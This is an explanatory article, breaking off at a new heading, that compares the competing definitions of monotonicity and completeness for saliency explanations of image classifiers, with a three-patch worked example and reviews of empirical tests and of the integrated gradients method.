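# Whether monotonicity and completeness hold for saliency explanations of image classifiers

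## What are saliency explanations, and what do monotonicity and completeness mean for them?

A saliency explanation marks the parts of an image that account for an image classifier's answer. The classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "wash basin". Nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from the network's millions of internal numbers, so saliency methods produce a heatmap over the image, or a piece of the image, that should show what the answer was based on. A radiologist might want such an explanation to see why a classifier found signs of a tumour in a scan.

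People who build and test saliency methods often ask for two properties, monotonicity and completeness. Monotonicity means, roughly, that more evidence should never count against the answer. Completeness means that the explanation should leave nothing out. Neither word has a single technical meaning. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the mathematical definitions of such properties and found that authors use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "completeness" without disagreeing about any fact, and a paper can cite a theorem about one kind of monotonicity to support a claim about another.

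### Scores, maps and regions

The network computes a number for each class on its list, and a last step, the softmax, usually turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest number becomes the label. The score is the network's output for the class in question, either the raw number before the softmax or the probability after it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the raw number, while *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) uses the probability. Contributions that add up to the raw number will generally not add up to the probability, so it matters which of the two a claim is about.

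An explanation can be a saliency map, an image-sized grid that gives every pixel or patch a number called its attribution. A positive attribution counts towards the class and a negative one against it, though some methods produce only positive numbers. An explanation can also be a region, a set of pixels without numbers that the method selects as sufficient or necessary for the answer. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) calls these two forms additive feature explanations and set-of-feature explanations. A map can be converted into a region by choosing a cut-off and keeping the highest-ranking pixels, but a region can't be converted into a map because it doesn't rank its pixels.

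Six methods come up often. The simplest computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of a late layer by their gradients and adds them up into a coarse heatmap. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a reference image, often plain black, to the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's value. Shapley values, which come from game theory, credit each patch with the change in the score when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the patches. LIME hides random combinations of image segments, fits a linear model to the resulting scores and uses the model's coefficients as attributions. ReX ranks pixels by their estimated causal responsibility for the label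 and uses that ranking to find a small set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the label.

These methods do not all measure the same thing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, distinguish local importance, where a pixel matters if changing it would change the output a lot, from global importance, where it matters if it contributes a large share of the output. For the function 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 5, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₁ contributes only 0.3 of the total of 5.3. Plain gradients measure local importance, while integrated gradients and Shapley values measure global importance.

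### Hiding pixels

Most definitions of monotonicity and completeness refer to what the classifier does when part of the image is missing. A classifier has no input for "missing", so the absent pixels must be replaced with other values, called the baseline. Common baselines are black, a blurred copy of the image, the mean colour, random noise, and pixels from another photograph. A method can also average the classifier's score over many baselines. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between averaging over baselines drawn without regard to the visible pixels and averaging over baselines that fit them. The two averages agree only if the pixels are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

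Attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input. From the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input, which does not change, and 1 to the second. Both results are correct because each compares the point with a different baseline.

The same dependence affects tests of explanations. A common test plots the classifier's score as pixels appear in order of importance (the insertion curve) and as they disappear in that order (the deletion curve). A good map should make the insertion curve rise quickly and the deletion curve fall quickly, so the grade is the area under the first minus the area under the second. Møller and colleagues graded three methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with different fillings. Their own method, Ra-NEM, got 0.466 with black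 and 0.261 with blur, while integrated gradients got 0.191 and 0.160. The order of the three methods stayed the same under black, blur and noise, but the gap between best and worst shrank to well under half its size when blur replaced black.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier responds to, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A heatmap that neatly outlines a bird is plausible even if the classifier responded to the branch instead of the bird.

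Gupta and colleagues call a test of a saliency map intrinsic if it uses only the network and the data, and extrinsic if it brings in human judgement or a supposed ground truth, such as a box around the object. A map that stays inside the box matches a person's judgement of where the object is, but it may not match what the network uses, since a network can learn any feature that reduces its training error, including features no person would notice. Kelly and Chockler (2025) make the same point about their own regions in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They do not claim that these regions, which are often very small, are easier to understand, but the regions are enough to make the classifier give its label.

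Monotonicity and completeness are faithfulness properties. They concern the classifier's outputs and the numbers or pixels in the explanation, and none of the definitions below depends on how the explanation looks to a person.

### An example with three patches

To compare the definitions, suppose a photograph of a bird on a branch is divided into three patches: the head (A), the wing (B) and a leaf (C). Each patch is either visible or replaced by the baseline, and the classifier keeps the label "bird" whenever the score for "bird" is at least 0.5. The scores for the eight possible combinations are as follows.

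| Visible patches | Score | Label kept? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | no |
| A (head) | 0.70 | yes |
| B (wing) | 0.40 | no |
| C (leaf) | 0.10 | no |
| A and B | 0.90 | yes |
| A and C | 0.45 | no |
| B and C | 0.35 | no |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | yes |

Adding the leaf to an empty picture doesn't change the score, but it lowers the score in every other case. The drop is largest when only the head is present, perhaps because a head among leaves resembles some other class.

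A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that patch is revealed, taken over every possible order. The three patches in this table can be revealed in six orders. The head comes first in two of them and raises the score by 0.60 each time. It comes second in two others, raising the score by 0.50 after the wing and by 0.35 after the leaf. In the remaining two it comes last and raises the score by 0.45 each time. The average for the head is about 0.49. The same procedure gives 0.29 for the wing and −0.08 for the leaf.

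In the formulas below, f(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible, N is the set of all patches, ∅ is the empty set, and aᵢ is the attribution of patch i.

### What monotonicity can mean

One meaning of monotonicity concerns only the classifier. Unmasking monotonicity holds in its score form if revealing more of the image never lowers the score, so that f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever S is part of T. It holds in its label form if, once the visible pixels are enough to produce the label, revealing more never changes it. Kelly and Chockler use the label form. They take the underlying definition from logic-based explanation, a neighbouring field that derives explanations by formal proof. Under that definition, a classifier is monotonic if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output, given some ordering of the classes. When the inputs are mask values, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0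 for a hidden one, this is exactly the label form. The definition would be a strange requirement for pixel brightness, since making a picture lighter isn't expected to make it look more like a bird.

The three-patch classifier fails both properties. Adding the leaf to the head lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.45, and the classifier no longer labels the image "bird". Adding the wing then raises the score to 0.80 and restores the label. Someone who looked only at the head and at the full picture would see "bird" both times and miss the loss of the label in between.

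With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the score form implies the label form. This implication fails for real classifiers, which have many classes. If "bird" rises from 0.40 to 0.42 while a rival class rises from 0.35 to 0.50, the label changes even though the score for "bird" went up. The label form doesn't imply the score form either, because going from the head and wing to the full picture lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80 without changing the label.

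Attribution monotonicity is a property of the method that produces the attributions. If a patch contributes at least as much in one classifier as in another, in every context, then its attribution in the first should be at least as large. Sarpong and Commey list this property as the consistency axiom, its name in the literature on SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. Suppose a second bird classifier scores 0.05 higher than the one in the table on every combination that includes the wing. The wing now adds 0.05 more in every context, so a method with this property must not lower its attribution. Its Shapley value rises from 0.29 to 0.34. Neither classifier has unmasking monotonicity, because the score still drops when the head and leaf are shown together, but this doesn't affect whether the method has attribution monotonicity.

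Subhash and colleagues state the condition only for removing a feature from the full input, rather than "in every context". Their version is harder to satisfy because it applies to many more pairs of classifiers. Shapley values can violate it, since a patch may matter a great deal in the full image and very little in all the other contexts that the Shapley average includes.

Other axioms have similar names. Strong monotonicity, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), also compares two models, but by their slopes instead of the added contribution. If neither model's output ever falls as a feature increases, and one model's output rises at least as steeply as the other's everywhere, the feature's attribution should be at least as large in the steeper model. For two linear models that differ in one coefficient, this means giving the feature more credit in the model with the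 larger coefficient. The axiom in *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) compares two inputs to a single model. If the output can only rise with a feature, a higher value of that feature should receive a higher attribution when everything else, including the baseline, is fixed. This suits credit scoring, where more overdue payments should mean more risk, but it hardly applies to pixels.

In a third sense, monotonicity is a test of one heatmap on one image. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya et al., 2019), which presents an IBM toolkit for explaining models, describes a test that starts from the baseline and adds the features with positive attributions, from least to most important. The heatmap passes if the probability rises at every step. The Shapley map of the bird passes because adding the wing raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, and then adding the head raises it to 0.90.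 The leaf is never added because its attribution is negative, so a heatmap can pass this test even when the classifier clearly violates unmasking monotonicity.

Nguyen and Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define monotonicity as the rank correlation between the size of each feature's attribution and an estimate of how imprecise the prediction becomes without that feature. Hiding the head, wing or leaf from the full picture changes the score by 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10 respectively. The Shapley values rank the patches in the same order, so the correlation is 1. Subhash and colleagues turn the test of Arya and colleagues into a correlation too, between each feature's importance and the score when only that feature is visible. For the bird, this correlation is 0.98. Unlike the step-by-step test in the toolkit paper, this version never shows two features together,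 so it would not detect interference between them.

Møller and colleagues use "monotonicity" for yet another condition. It requires the best-scoring single patch to be in the best-scoring pair, that pair to be in the best-scoring three, and so on. The bird satisfies it because the best patch is the head and the best pair is the head and wing. If the wing and leaf together had scored 0.95, the best pair would have left out the head, and no ranking of the three patches could have captured both the best patch and the best pair. Møller and colleagues call the condition "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", and they add that anyone who displays a single ranked heatmap tacitly assumes it, because otherwise each size of region would need its own map.

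### What completeness can mean

Sum completeness, the oldest of the five main meanings, requires the attributions to add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. For the bird, 0.49 + 0.29 − 0.08 = 0.70, which is 0.80 − 0.10. The property is called efficiency in work on Shapley values, local accuracy in work on SHAP, and summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. Sarpong and Commey treat these as versions of one requirement that differ slightly in where they put the baseline's score.

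Attributions can add up to the correct total even if they don't individually match the effect of removing each feature. The head's attribution is 0.49, but hiding the head from the full picture lowers the score by 0.45. Subhash and colleagues describe a stricter property, sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of every set of n features to sum to the drop in the score when those features are removed. A method can satisfy it only where the network behaves like a linear function between the input and the baseline.

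Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more abstractly, on the idea that a map which encodes the whole computation should allow one to redo it. A saliency map is complete if some fixed rule that makes real use of the map can recover the output from the map and the image, for every network and every image. In a second version, the rule is also given the baseline image and its map, and has to recover only the difference between the two outputs.

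Adding up the attributions is one such rule, so sum completeness implies the version with a baseline. The converse is false. For example, suppose a linear function has weights 2 and 3 and a constant of 10, and the map consists of the weights themselves. At the input (1, 2), the output is 8 higher than at a baseline of zero, but the map sums to 5. Multiplying each weight by its input before adding gives 8, so the map satisfies the version with a baseline but not sum completeness. Without a baseline to cancel the constant, no rule can recover the full output of 18, because the map doesn't contain the constant. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by noting that a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, while a map has room for only D.

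Gupta and colleagues take the term "complete" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement. Here the statement is that the network assigns a given label to the image, and the map serves as the proof. To test completeness, they reveal the pixels in order of importance against a grey background and average the label's score over all the stages. A map is α-complete if this average is at least α times the original score. For the bird, with the order head, wing, leaf, the stages score 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80. Their average is 0.80, the same as the original score, so α is 1, but only because an overshoot at the second stage makes up for a shortfall at the first. With the order leaf, wing, head, the average drops to 0.42 and α to 0.52.

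In one of their real examples, the network gave a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk". Two maps from their own method averaged 0.65 and 0.70, giving completeness scores of 0.97 and 1. The second score is exactly 1 because they cap the measure there. A map from an earlier method averaged 0.43, giving a score of 0.64.

In logic, a proof system should also be sound, meaning it proves nothing false, and Gupta and colleagues argue that saliency needs the same check. The outline of the visible pixels can itself carry a signal to the network. They took a photograph of a bird to which their network gave a probability of at most one in 100,000 for "frog", and made a mask for "frog" anyway. The mask raised the average score for "frog" to about 0.71. Since the method can produce a high score for a wrong label, a high score for the right label is weak evidence for that label.

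*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness as the share of the information used by the network that lies in the features the map marks with a positive attribution. If the head held three units of this information, the wing two and the leaf none, a map that marked only the head would score 3/5. A map that marked everything would score 1, so the paper pairs completeness with soundness, the share of the total attribution that falls on features carrying information the network uses. This differs from the soundness that Gupta and colleagues test with frogs.

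Nobody can observe how much information the network takes from each pixel, so Li and colleagues compare methods indirectly. They remove every feature whose attribution exceeds a threshold, fill the gaps, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls over a whole dataset. A larger fall indicates that the map highlighted more of what the network uses.

Kelly and Chockler apply completeness to regions. A region is sufficient if the classifier keeps its label when everything else is hidden, and necessary if hiding the region alone makes the classifier lose the label. A complete explanation is a region that is both, with no smaller region inside it that is also both. The head qualifies because it scores 0.70 alone, while the wing and leaf score only 0.35 without it. Kelly and Chockler also allow a confidence requirement. If the region has to keep 90% of the original score, the head falls just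 short of the required 0.72, so the explanation must include both the head and the wing, which together score 0.90. If the region has to match the original score exactly, only the full picture qualifies, because the leaf lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80. Kelly and Chockler introduce this last variant as their counterpart to Srinivas and Fleuret's completeness, since it too must reproduce the classifier's confidence along with its label, but they state that the older term means something different.

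The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Meaning | Formula | In one line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking monotonicity | If S ⊆ T, then f(S) ≤ f(T); label form: if S keeps the label, so does T | Showing more never hurts | Kelly and Chockler, for the label form |
| Attribution monotonicity | If f′(S ∪ {i}) − f′(S) ≥ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) for every S without i, then aᵢ(f′) ≥ aᵢ(f) | A patch that does more gets no less credit | Sarpong and Commey |
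| Monotonicity as a grade, by steps | f rises each time a patch with aᵢ > 0 joins, from smallest aᵢ to largest | Adding positive evidence raises the score | Arya and colleagues |
| Monotonicity as a grade, by rank | Spearman correlation of the size of aᵢ with the estimated loss from not knowing patch i | Bigger numbers go with bigger effects | Nguyen and Martínez |
| Sum completeness | Σ aᵢ = f(N) − f(∅) | The numbers add up | Sarpong and Commey |
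| Completeness as recovery | φ(map, image) = output, for one rule φ and all networks and images | The map and image determine the output | Srinivas and Fleuret |
| Completeness as retention | Average of f over the top 1, 2, 3 … patches ≥ α · f(N) | The marked pixels keep the score up | Gupta and colleagues |
| Completeness as coverage | Information in useful patches that the map marks ÷ information in all useful patches | The map finds everything the network uses | Li and colleagues |
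| Complete explanation | S keeps the label, N without S loses it, and no smaller part of S does both | The region is enough, and the rest is not | Kelly and Chockler |

### Why one verdict does not settle another

The definitions describe different objects. Unmasking monotonicity is a property of a classifier, an image and a baseline, and doesn't depend on any heatmap. Attribution monotonicity is a property of a method across all classifiers. The grades apply to one heatmap of one image. A proof that Shapley values satisfy the consistency axiom therefore gives no reason to expect that revealing more of a photograph will raise the score, and a classifier that changes its label when a leaf is revealed doesn't contradict the proof.

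The same map can satisfy one sense of completeness and fail another. If a map gives the leaf an attribution of 0.60, the wing 0.10 and the head 0, the total is 0.70, so the map has perfect sum completeness. But it ranks the patches in the worst possible order, with a retention of 0.52, and its top patch is neither sufficient nor necessary for the label. If the map instead gives the head 3, the wing 2 and the leaf 1, retention is perfect, but the sum is 6, which corresponds to nothing in the table.

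A complete explanation can also omit a patch that matters. The head alone is a complete explanation by Kelly and Chockler's definition, yet hiding only the wing drops the score to 0.45 and the image loses its label. A reader who took "complete" to mean that the explanation includes every patch that matters would wrongly conclude that the wing played no part.

Some of the definitions depend on one another, though seldom in ways their names suggest. To infer coverage from accuracy, Li and colleagues assume that if the network performs worse on one set of features than on another, the first set holds less useful information. Information in their framework is never negative, so a larger set always holds at least as much as any part of it. Their assumption therefore implies that accuracy never falls when features are added to the input, which is unmasking monotonicity for a whole dataset. Li and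 colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for fully trained networks, and accuracy over thousands of pictures may well be steadier than the score of a single one. For the bird, the same assumption would require the head and leaf together to hold less information than the head alone, which is impossible in their framework.

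## Does showing a classifier more of an image ever change its answer?

Showing a classifier more of an image can change its answer. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that ResNet50, a convolutional network, labels "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46. A small set of the photograph's pixels produces the same label when zeros replace the rest. Adding a few more of its pixels (10 according to the figure caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Restoring the full photograph changes it back to "ladybug". This violates the label form of unmasking monotonicity, as adding the leaf to the head did in the bird example.

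This finding is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it, because the older test covers only a few carefully chosen regions of each image. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) compared regions of increasing size and found that the score never fell as the area grew for 98.45% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They concluded that the network mostly integrates evidence monotonically.

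### How the 2019 regions were chosen

An extremal perturbation is the region of a given size that gets the highest score for the class. Fong and Vedaldi had earlier searched for a good mask by maximising the score minus two penalties, one for the mask's area and one for an irregular shape. The result depended on the weight given to each penalty, and there was no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. The 2019 method fixes the area and smoothness in advance and maximises only the score.

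Suppose the chosen area is 10% of the image. The mask gives every pixel a value from 0 (fully blurred) to 1 (unchanged). The search starts with every value at 1 and runs for 1,600 steps. Each step adjusts the mask in the direction that raises the score of the correct class. The score here is the raw number before the softmax in VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014.

To hold the area at 10%, the algorithm sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list whose first 90% of values are 0 and last 10% are 1. The penalty is the squared difference between the two lists. Its weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search, so the final mask is close to the target size and most of its values are near 0 or 1.

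The smoothness limit is there because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that trigger adversarial effects, meaning unusual responses that tell us little about how the network handles ordinary images. Fong and colleagues therefore optimise a coarser grid of values, m̄, and spread each value over its neighbourhood with a fixed, bump-shaped kernel k. Each pixel u then takes the largest value that reaches it:

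m(u) = maxᵥ k(u − v) · m̄(v)

An ordinary blur would average these values and leave the whole mask grey. Taking the maximum keeps the inside of the region at 1, while the kernel limits how sharply the mask can drop at the edge. (The actual algorithm uses a smooth approximation of the maximum, which is easier to optimise.)

The search runs separately for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. If mₐ is the best mask of area a, the method then looks for the smallest area at which the region scores at least as high as the full image:

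a* = min {a : f(mₐ) ≥ f(N)}

The method presents the region at a* as its explanation. If each search found the best mask, no smaller smooth region reaches the full image's score.

### What the 98.45% covers

An image passes the monotonicity test if, for any two areas below a*, the best region found at the larger area scores at least as high as the best region found at the smaller one. This is much weaker than unmasking monotonicity, which concerns every region and everything one could add to it. The test compares only one region at each size, and because the searches are separate, the larger region doesn't have to contain the smaller one. An image can therefore pass even when most additions to a region would lower the score.

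The bird from the three-patch example passes this test because its best single patch, the head, scores 0.70 and its best pair, the head and wing, scores 0.90. The test doesn't include the head and leaf, a pair for which the classifier no longer gives the original label.

The test also stops at a*. For the bird, the head and wing already score higher than the full picture's 0.80, so the test doesn't include larger regions. If it did, the next step would be a failure, because the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Fong and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a porcupine, where a region covering about 15% of the image scores higher than the whole image. Whenever the region at a* scores strictly higher than the full image, the score has to fall somewhere between a* and 100%, so a test that continued to the full image would count all of these images as failures.

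Kelly and Chockler report a similar case with a photograph of a wash basin. The classifier gives the label "wash basin" a probability of 0.757 when it is shown one region and 0.6 when it is shown the whole photograph. The label stays the same, so this violates the score form of unmasking monotonicity but not the label form.

If the 2019 test used the same six areas as the paper's other experiments, some images could hardly fail it. An image with an a* of 5% or 10% has at most one area below a*, so there is nothing to compare. An image with an a* of 20% has only one comparison, between 5% and 10%. The 98.45% figure includes these images along with those that had more comparisons.

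The six areas are also too far apart in size to reveal a case like the ladybug. VGG16 normally takes 224 by 224 pixel images, so going from 5% to 10% adds about 2,500 pixels, while the ladybug image's label changed after 10 or 20. And the test tracks the raw score of the correct class, which can rise even when the label changes to another class.

The 98.45% figure does support the narrower conclusion that, until a region matches the full image's score, there is nearly always a larger region that scores at least as well. Someone enlarging a highlighted region can therefore expect to find an addition that won't lower the score, but can't assume this of any particular addition.

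### Averaging over regions

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, use a different weak form of monotonicity. They average the score over every way of leaving k parts of the image visible, and require this average to rise with k. The bird passes this test too, with averages of 0.10, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.80 for zero, one, two and three visible patches.

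Zhang and colleagues tested the condition on four image classifiers, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet. They divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks and merged neighbouring blocks until 13 parts were left. This gave 8,192 combinations of visible and hidden parts, few enough to run them all. The condition held for most inputs across these and the other kinds of model in the study, including language models.

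Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, rely on the same condition and explain why little can be inferred from it about any particular region. The parts added to a region may be irrelevant to the class or count against it. Averaging over all regions of the same size smooths out these cases, but the average still doesn't always rise. In the three language models that Ren and colleagues tested, it rose throughout for between 84.52% and 89.87% of sentences.

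An image can pass both the best-region test and the average test and still lose its label when one more patch is revealed. Neither test bounds how often this happens. Measuring the frequency would require starting with a region known to be sufficient and adding patches to it.

### A direct test with concepts

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, adding concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels. They treat a classifier as an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, followed by a head, which turns the embedding into a label. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of embeddings. They obtain these directions from written captions using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space.

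Erasing a concept means changing the embedding as little as possible so that it has no component along that concept's direction, while keeping the strength of the other concepts the same. Sufficiency and the label form of monotonicity are then defined as they are for pixels, with erased concepts in place of hidden pixels.

The test covered ten behaviours, which are groups of images that a model treats alike, such as the cats it labels correctly or the lakes it mistakes for pasture. For each behaviour, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 sufficient sets that applied to the most images and picked five images for each set. They then restored ten random concepts one at a time and checked the label after each, for a total of 2,500 checks per behaviour. In a reverse test, they started from sets whose erasure changes the label, erased ten more concepts, and checked whether the original label came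 back.

| Model | Behaviour | Label kept as concepts return | Label still changed as more concepts go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Deer, correct | 87.80% | 88.84% |
| CLIP | Horse-like animal mistaken for car | too few images | 92.32% |
| ResNet18 | Car, correct | 72.20% | 87.16% |
| ResNet18 | Truck mistaken for something else | 65.46% | 93.93% |
| ResNet18, satellite images | Annual crop, correct | 70.88% | 72.04% |
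| ResNet18, satellite images | River mistaken for annual crop | 52.52% | 89.96% |
| VGG19 | Cat, correct | 75.32% | 75.76% |
| VGG19 | Deer mistaken for car | too few images | 83.40% |
| VGG19, satellite images | Annual crop, correct | 98.86% | 78.60% |
| VGG19, satellite images | Lake mistaken for pasture | 99.12% | 79.64% |

Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity is "not strictly satisfied", but they consider the rates high enough to use it as an approximation. That is easier to accept for VGG19 on satellite images than for ResNet18 on rivers, where the label failed the test in nearly half of the checks. The percentages are also averages over all ten steps, so the share of cases that kept the label through every step can't be higher and may be much lower.

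They defend their design by pointing out that it concentrates on the cases where failure is most likely. Their vocabularies contain 150 to 300 concepts. A random combination would keep about half of them, leaving the embedding so close to the original that the label would probably not change. Their test instead stays near the smallest sufficient sets, where almost all the other concepts are missing.

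The same reasoning may explain the ladybug. When a region is as small as possible, its label often has only a slight lead over other classes. In the photograph of the wash basin, the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.04 on the small sufficient region, compared with 0.6 on the full photograph. With a probability that low, a few added pixels that favour another class could change the label.

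The percentages can't be used as estimates for pixels, though. The concept test erases concepts only after the encoder has processed the complete image, so it doesn't measure any interference between neighbouring patches inside the encoder. Revealing a patch would also change many concepts at once, whereas the erasure method is meant to change one and hold the rest steady. The label could be more or less stable under added pixels than under added concepts.

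### How much is known about pixels

In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) set random pixels to zero in images given to a ResNet50 and found that the network's "activation" was highest when 60 to 80% of the pixels were gone. Other architectures showed the same pattern. This looks at first like evidence that showing less of an image can help a classifier, but Luo and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs investigation.

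But "activation" here is the average size of the gradient, not the class score. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the pixels. A probability close to 1 barely responds to such changes, while one near 0.5 responds much more. Hiding pixels could therefore raise the gradient just by making the classifier less certain. The result doesn't show that the score went up, so it is weak evidence against unmasking monotonicity.

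The evidence that adding pixels can make a classifier lose a label comes from one photograph in one network. That is enough to disprove the claim that image classifiers are always monotonic, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Kelly and Chockler ran their method on thousands of images with ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, a vision transformer, but they don't report how often added pixels change the label.

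The available rates come from older networks. VGG dates from 2014, ResNet from 2015 and CLIP from 2021, so even the two studies from 2026 cover designs at least five years old. A pixel version of the concept test would be simple to run on a current model. It would start with a sufficient region, reveal random patches around it one at a time, and count how often the label changes.

### What depends on the property

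This most immediately affects how people read a sufficient region. Someone who learns that the small set of pixels in the ladybug image is enough for the label will probably assume that those pixels produce the label whatever surrounds them. Kelly and Chockler distinguish between sufficiency in one context, with everything else hidden, and sufficiency in many contexts, with other parts of the image visible too. If the classifier had the label form of unmasking monotonicity, the first would imply the second, and a single run of the classifier would prove both.

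Without monotonicity, a region that is sufficient in one context may not be in another, so each context needs its own check. If an image is divided into 196 patches and the region covers ten of them, the other 186 can be revealed in 2¹⁸⁶ combinations, or about 10⁵⁶, which is too many to test. Testing a region against a black background can therefore show that it is sufficient against black, but its sufficiency in other contexts remains an assumption.

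Canizales and colleagues use the same shortcut for concepts. They prove that, under monotonicity, one run of the head can replace a check of every combination. They also prove that the assumption is unnecessary for minimal sets whose erasure changes the label. If erasing only part of such a set changed the label, the full set wouldn't be minimal. This argument doesn't work for sufficient sets, because a combination that changes the label may involve concepts outside the set.

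Logic-based explanation depends on monotonicity even more heavily. Such an explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 overview of the field, describes an algorithm that uses monotonicity to find such a set easily. The algorithm keeps two copies of the input and goes through the features one at a time, setting each to its lowest value in the first copy and its highest in the second. If both copies still get the same class, monotonicity guarantees that every input between them does too, so the feature can stay free. Otherwise the algorithm restores the feature's original value. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

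This takes a number of runs roughly proportional to the number of features, instead of one run for every possible combination of values. But *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) proves that even for a monotonic classifier, it is NP-complete to decide whether there are more than half as many explanations as features, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. For an image classifier, even the method itself is unreliable, because inputs between two copies with the same class may get a different class.

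A common alternative is to start from the full image and remove patches until no more can be removed without losing the label. This can also go wrong without monotonicity. Suppose the bird's head and wing together had scored 0.45 instead of 0.90. Hiding any one patch from the full picture would then lose the label, so the search would stop immediately and return the whole picture, even though the head alone, at 0.70, is sufficient. To reach the head, the search would have to pass through a pair of patches that loses the label.

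In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show that monotonicity can make explanations much easier to compute. They call a set of features sufficient if the label stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the remaining features vary at random. For a single prediction, adding a feature to the set can lower that probability. As a result, finding a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set is NP-hard, even for decision trees, which are far simpler than neural networks. When the probability is averaged over all inputs, it never falls as the set grows, and the same task can be done in polynomial time. For neural networks, this result holds when the random values come from a fixed dataset.

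A pixel can help on average and still count against the label of a particular image. Suppose half of all images are birds, and one pixel is bright in 90% of the birds and dark in 90% of the other images. A random image has a 0.5 chance of sharing a given image's label. If the random image must also match the given image at that pixel, the chance rises to 0.9 for most images but falls to 0.1 for a bird with a dark pixel. The average over all images is 0.82.

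The efficient method of Bassan and colleagues therefore identifies the features that usually determine a classifier's labels across a whole dataset. This is useful for a table, where each column always means the same thing. It is less useful for photographs, where a bird can be anywhere in the frame, and it doesn't explain why the classifier gave one photograph its label.

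## Which attribution methods satisfy completeness and monotonicity by construction?

Exact Shapley values have both sum completeness and attribution monotonicity for any classifier. Integrated gradients has sum completeness and a weaker form of monotonicity, which compares how steeply two classifiers respond to a pixel. Plain gradients, gradient times input, Grad-CAM and LIME generally have neither. Whether a method has either property follows from its formula, so a proof or a single counterexample can settle it.

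### Integrated gradients

Write x for the image and x′ for the baseline. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph. In the formula for pixel i's attribution, the integral is the average gradient along this line:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

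Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method and proved that these attributions have sum completeness. Let h(t) be the score at the point t. Each pixel moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the score changes at the rate

h′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns each pixel's term on the right into aᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is the image's score minus the baseline's score. The same argument works for any smooth curve from baseline to image. Changing the curve can change each pixel's share of the total but not the total itself, which depends only on the endpoints.

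The proof needs the gradient to exist along almost all of the line. Modern networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, but the line usually crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception, max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The whole line lies on a kink, so the attributions don't exist.

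Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of evenly spaced points, so the attributions add up only approximately to the difference in score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in score and to add steps if the two disagree. Individual attributions can still be wrong when the sum is correct, because an overestimate for one pixel can cancel an underestimate for another.

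### When the score levels off

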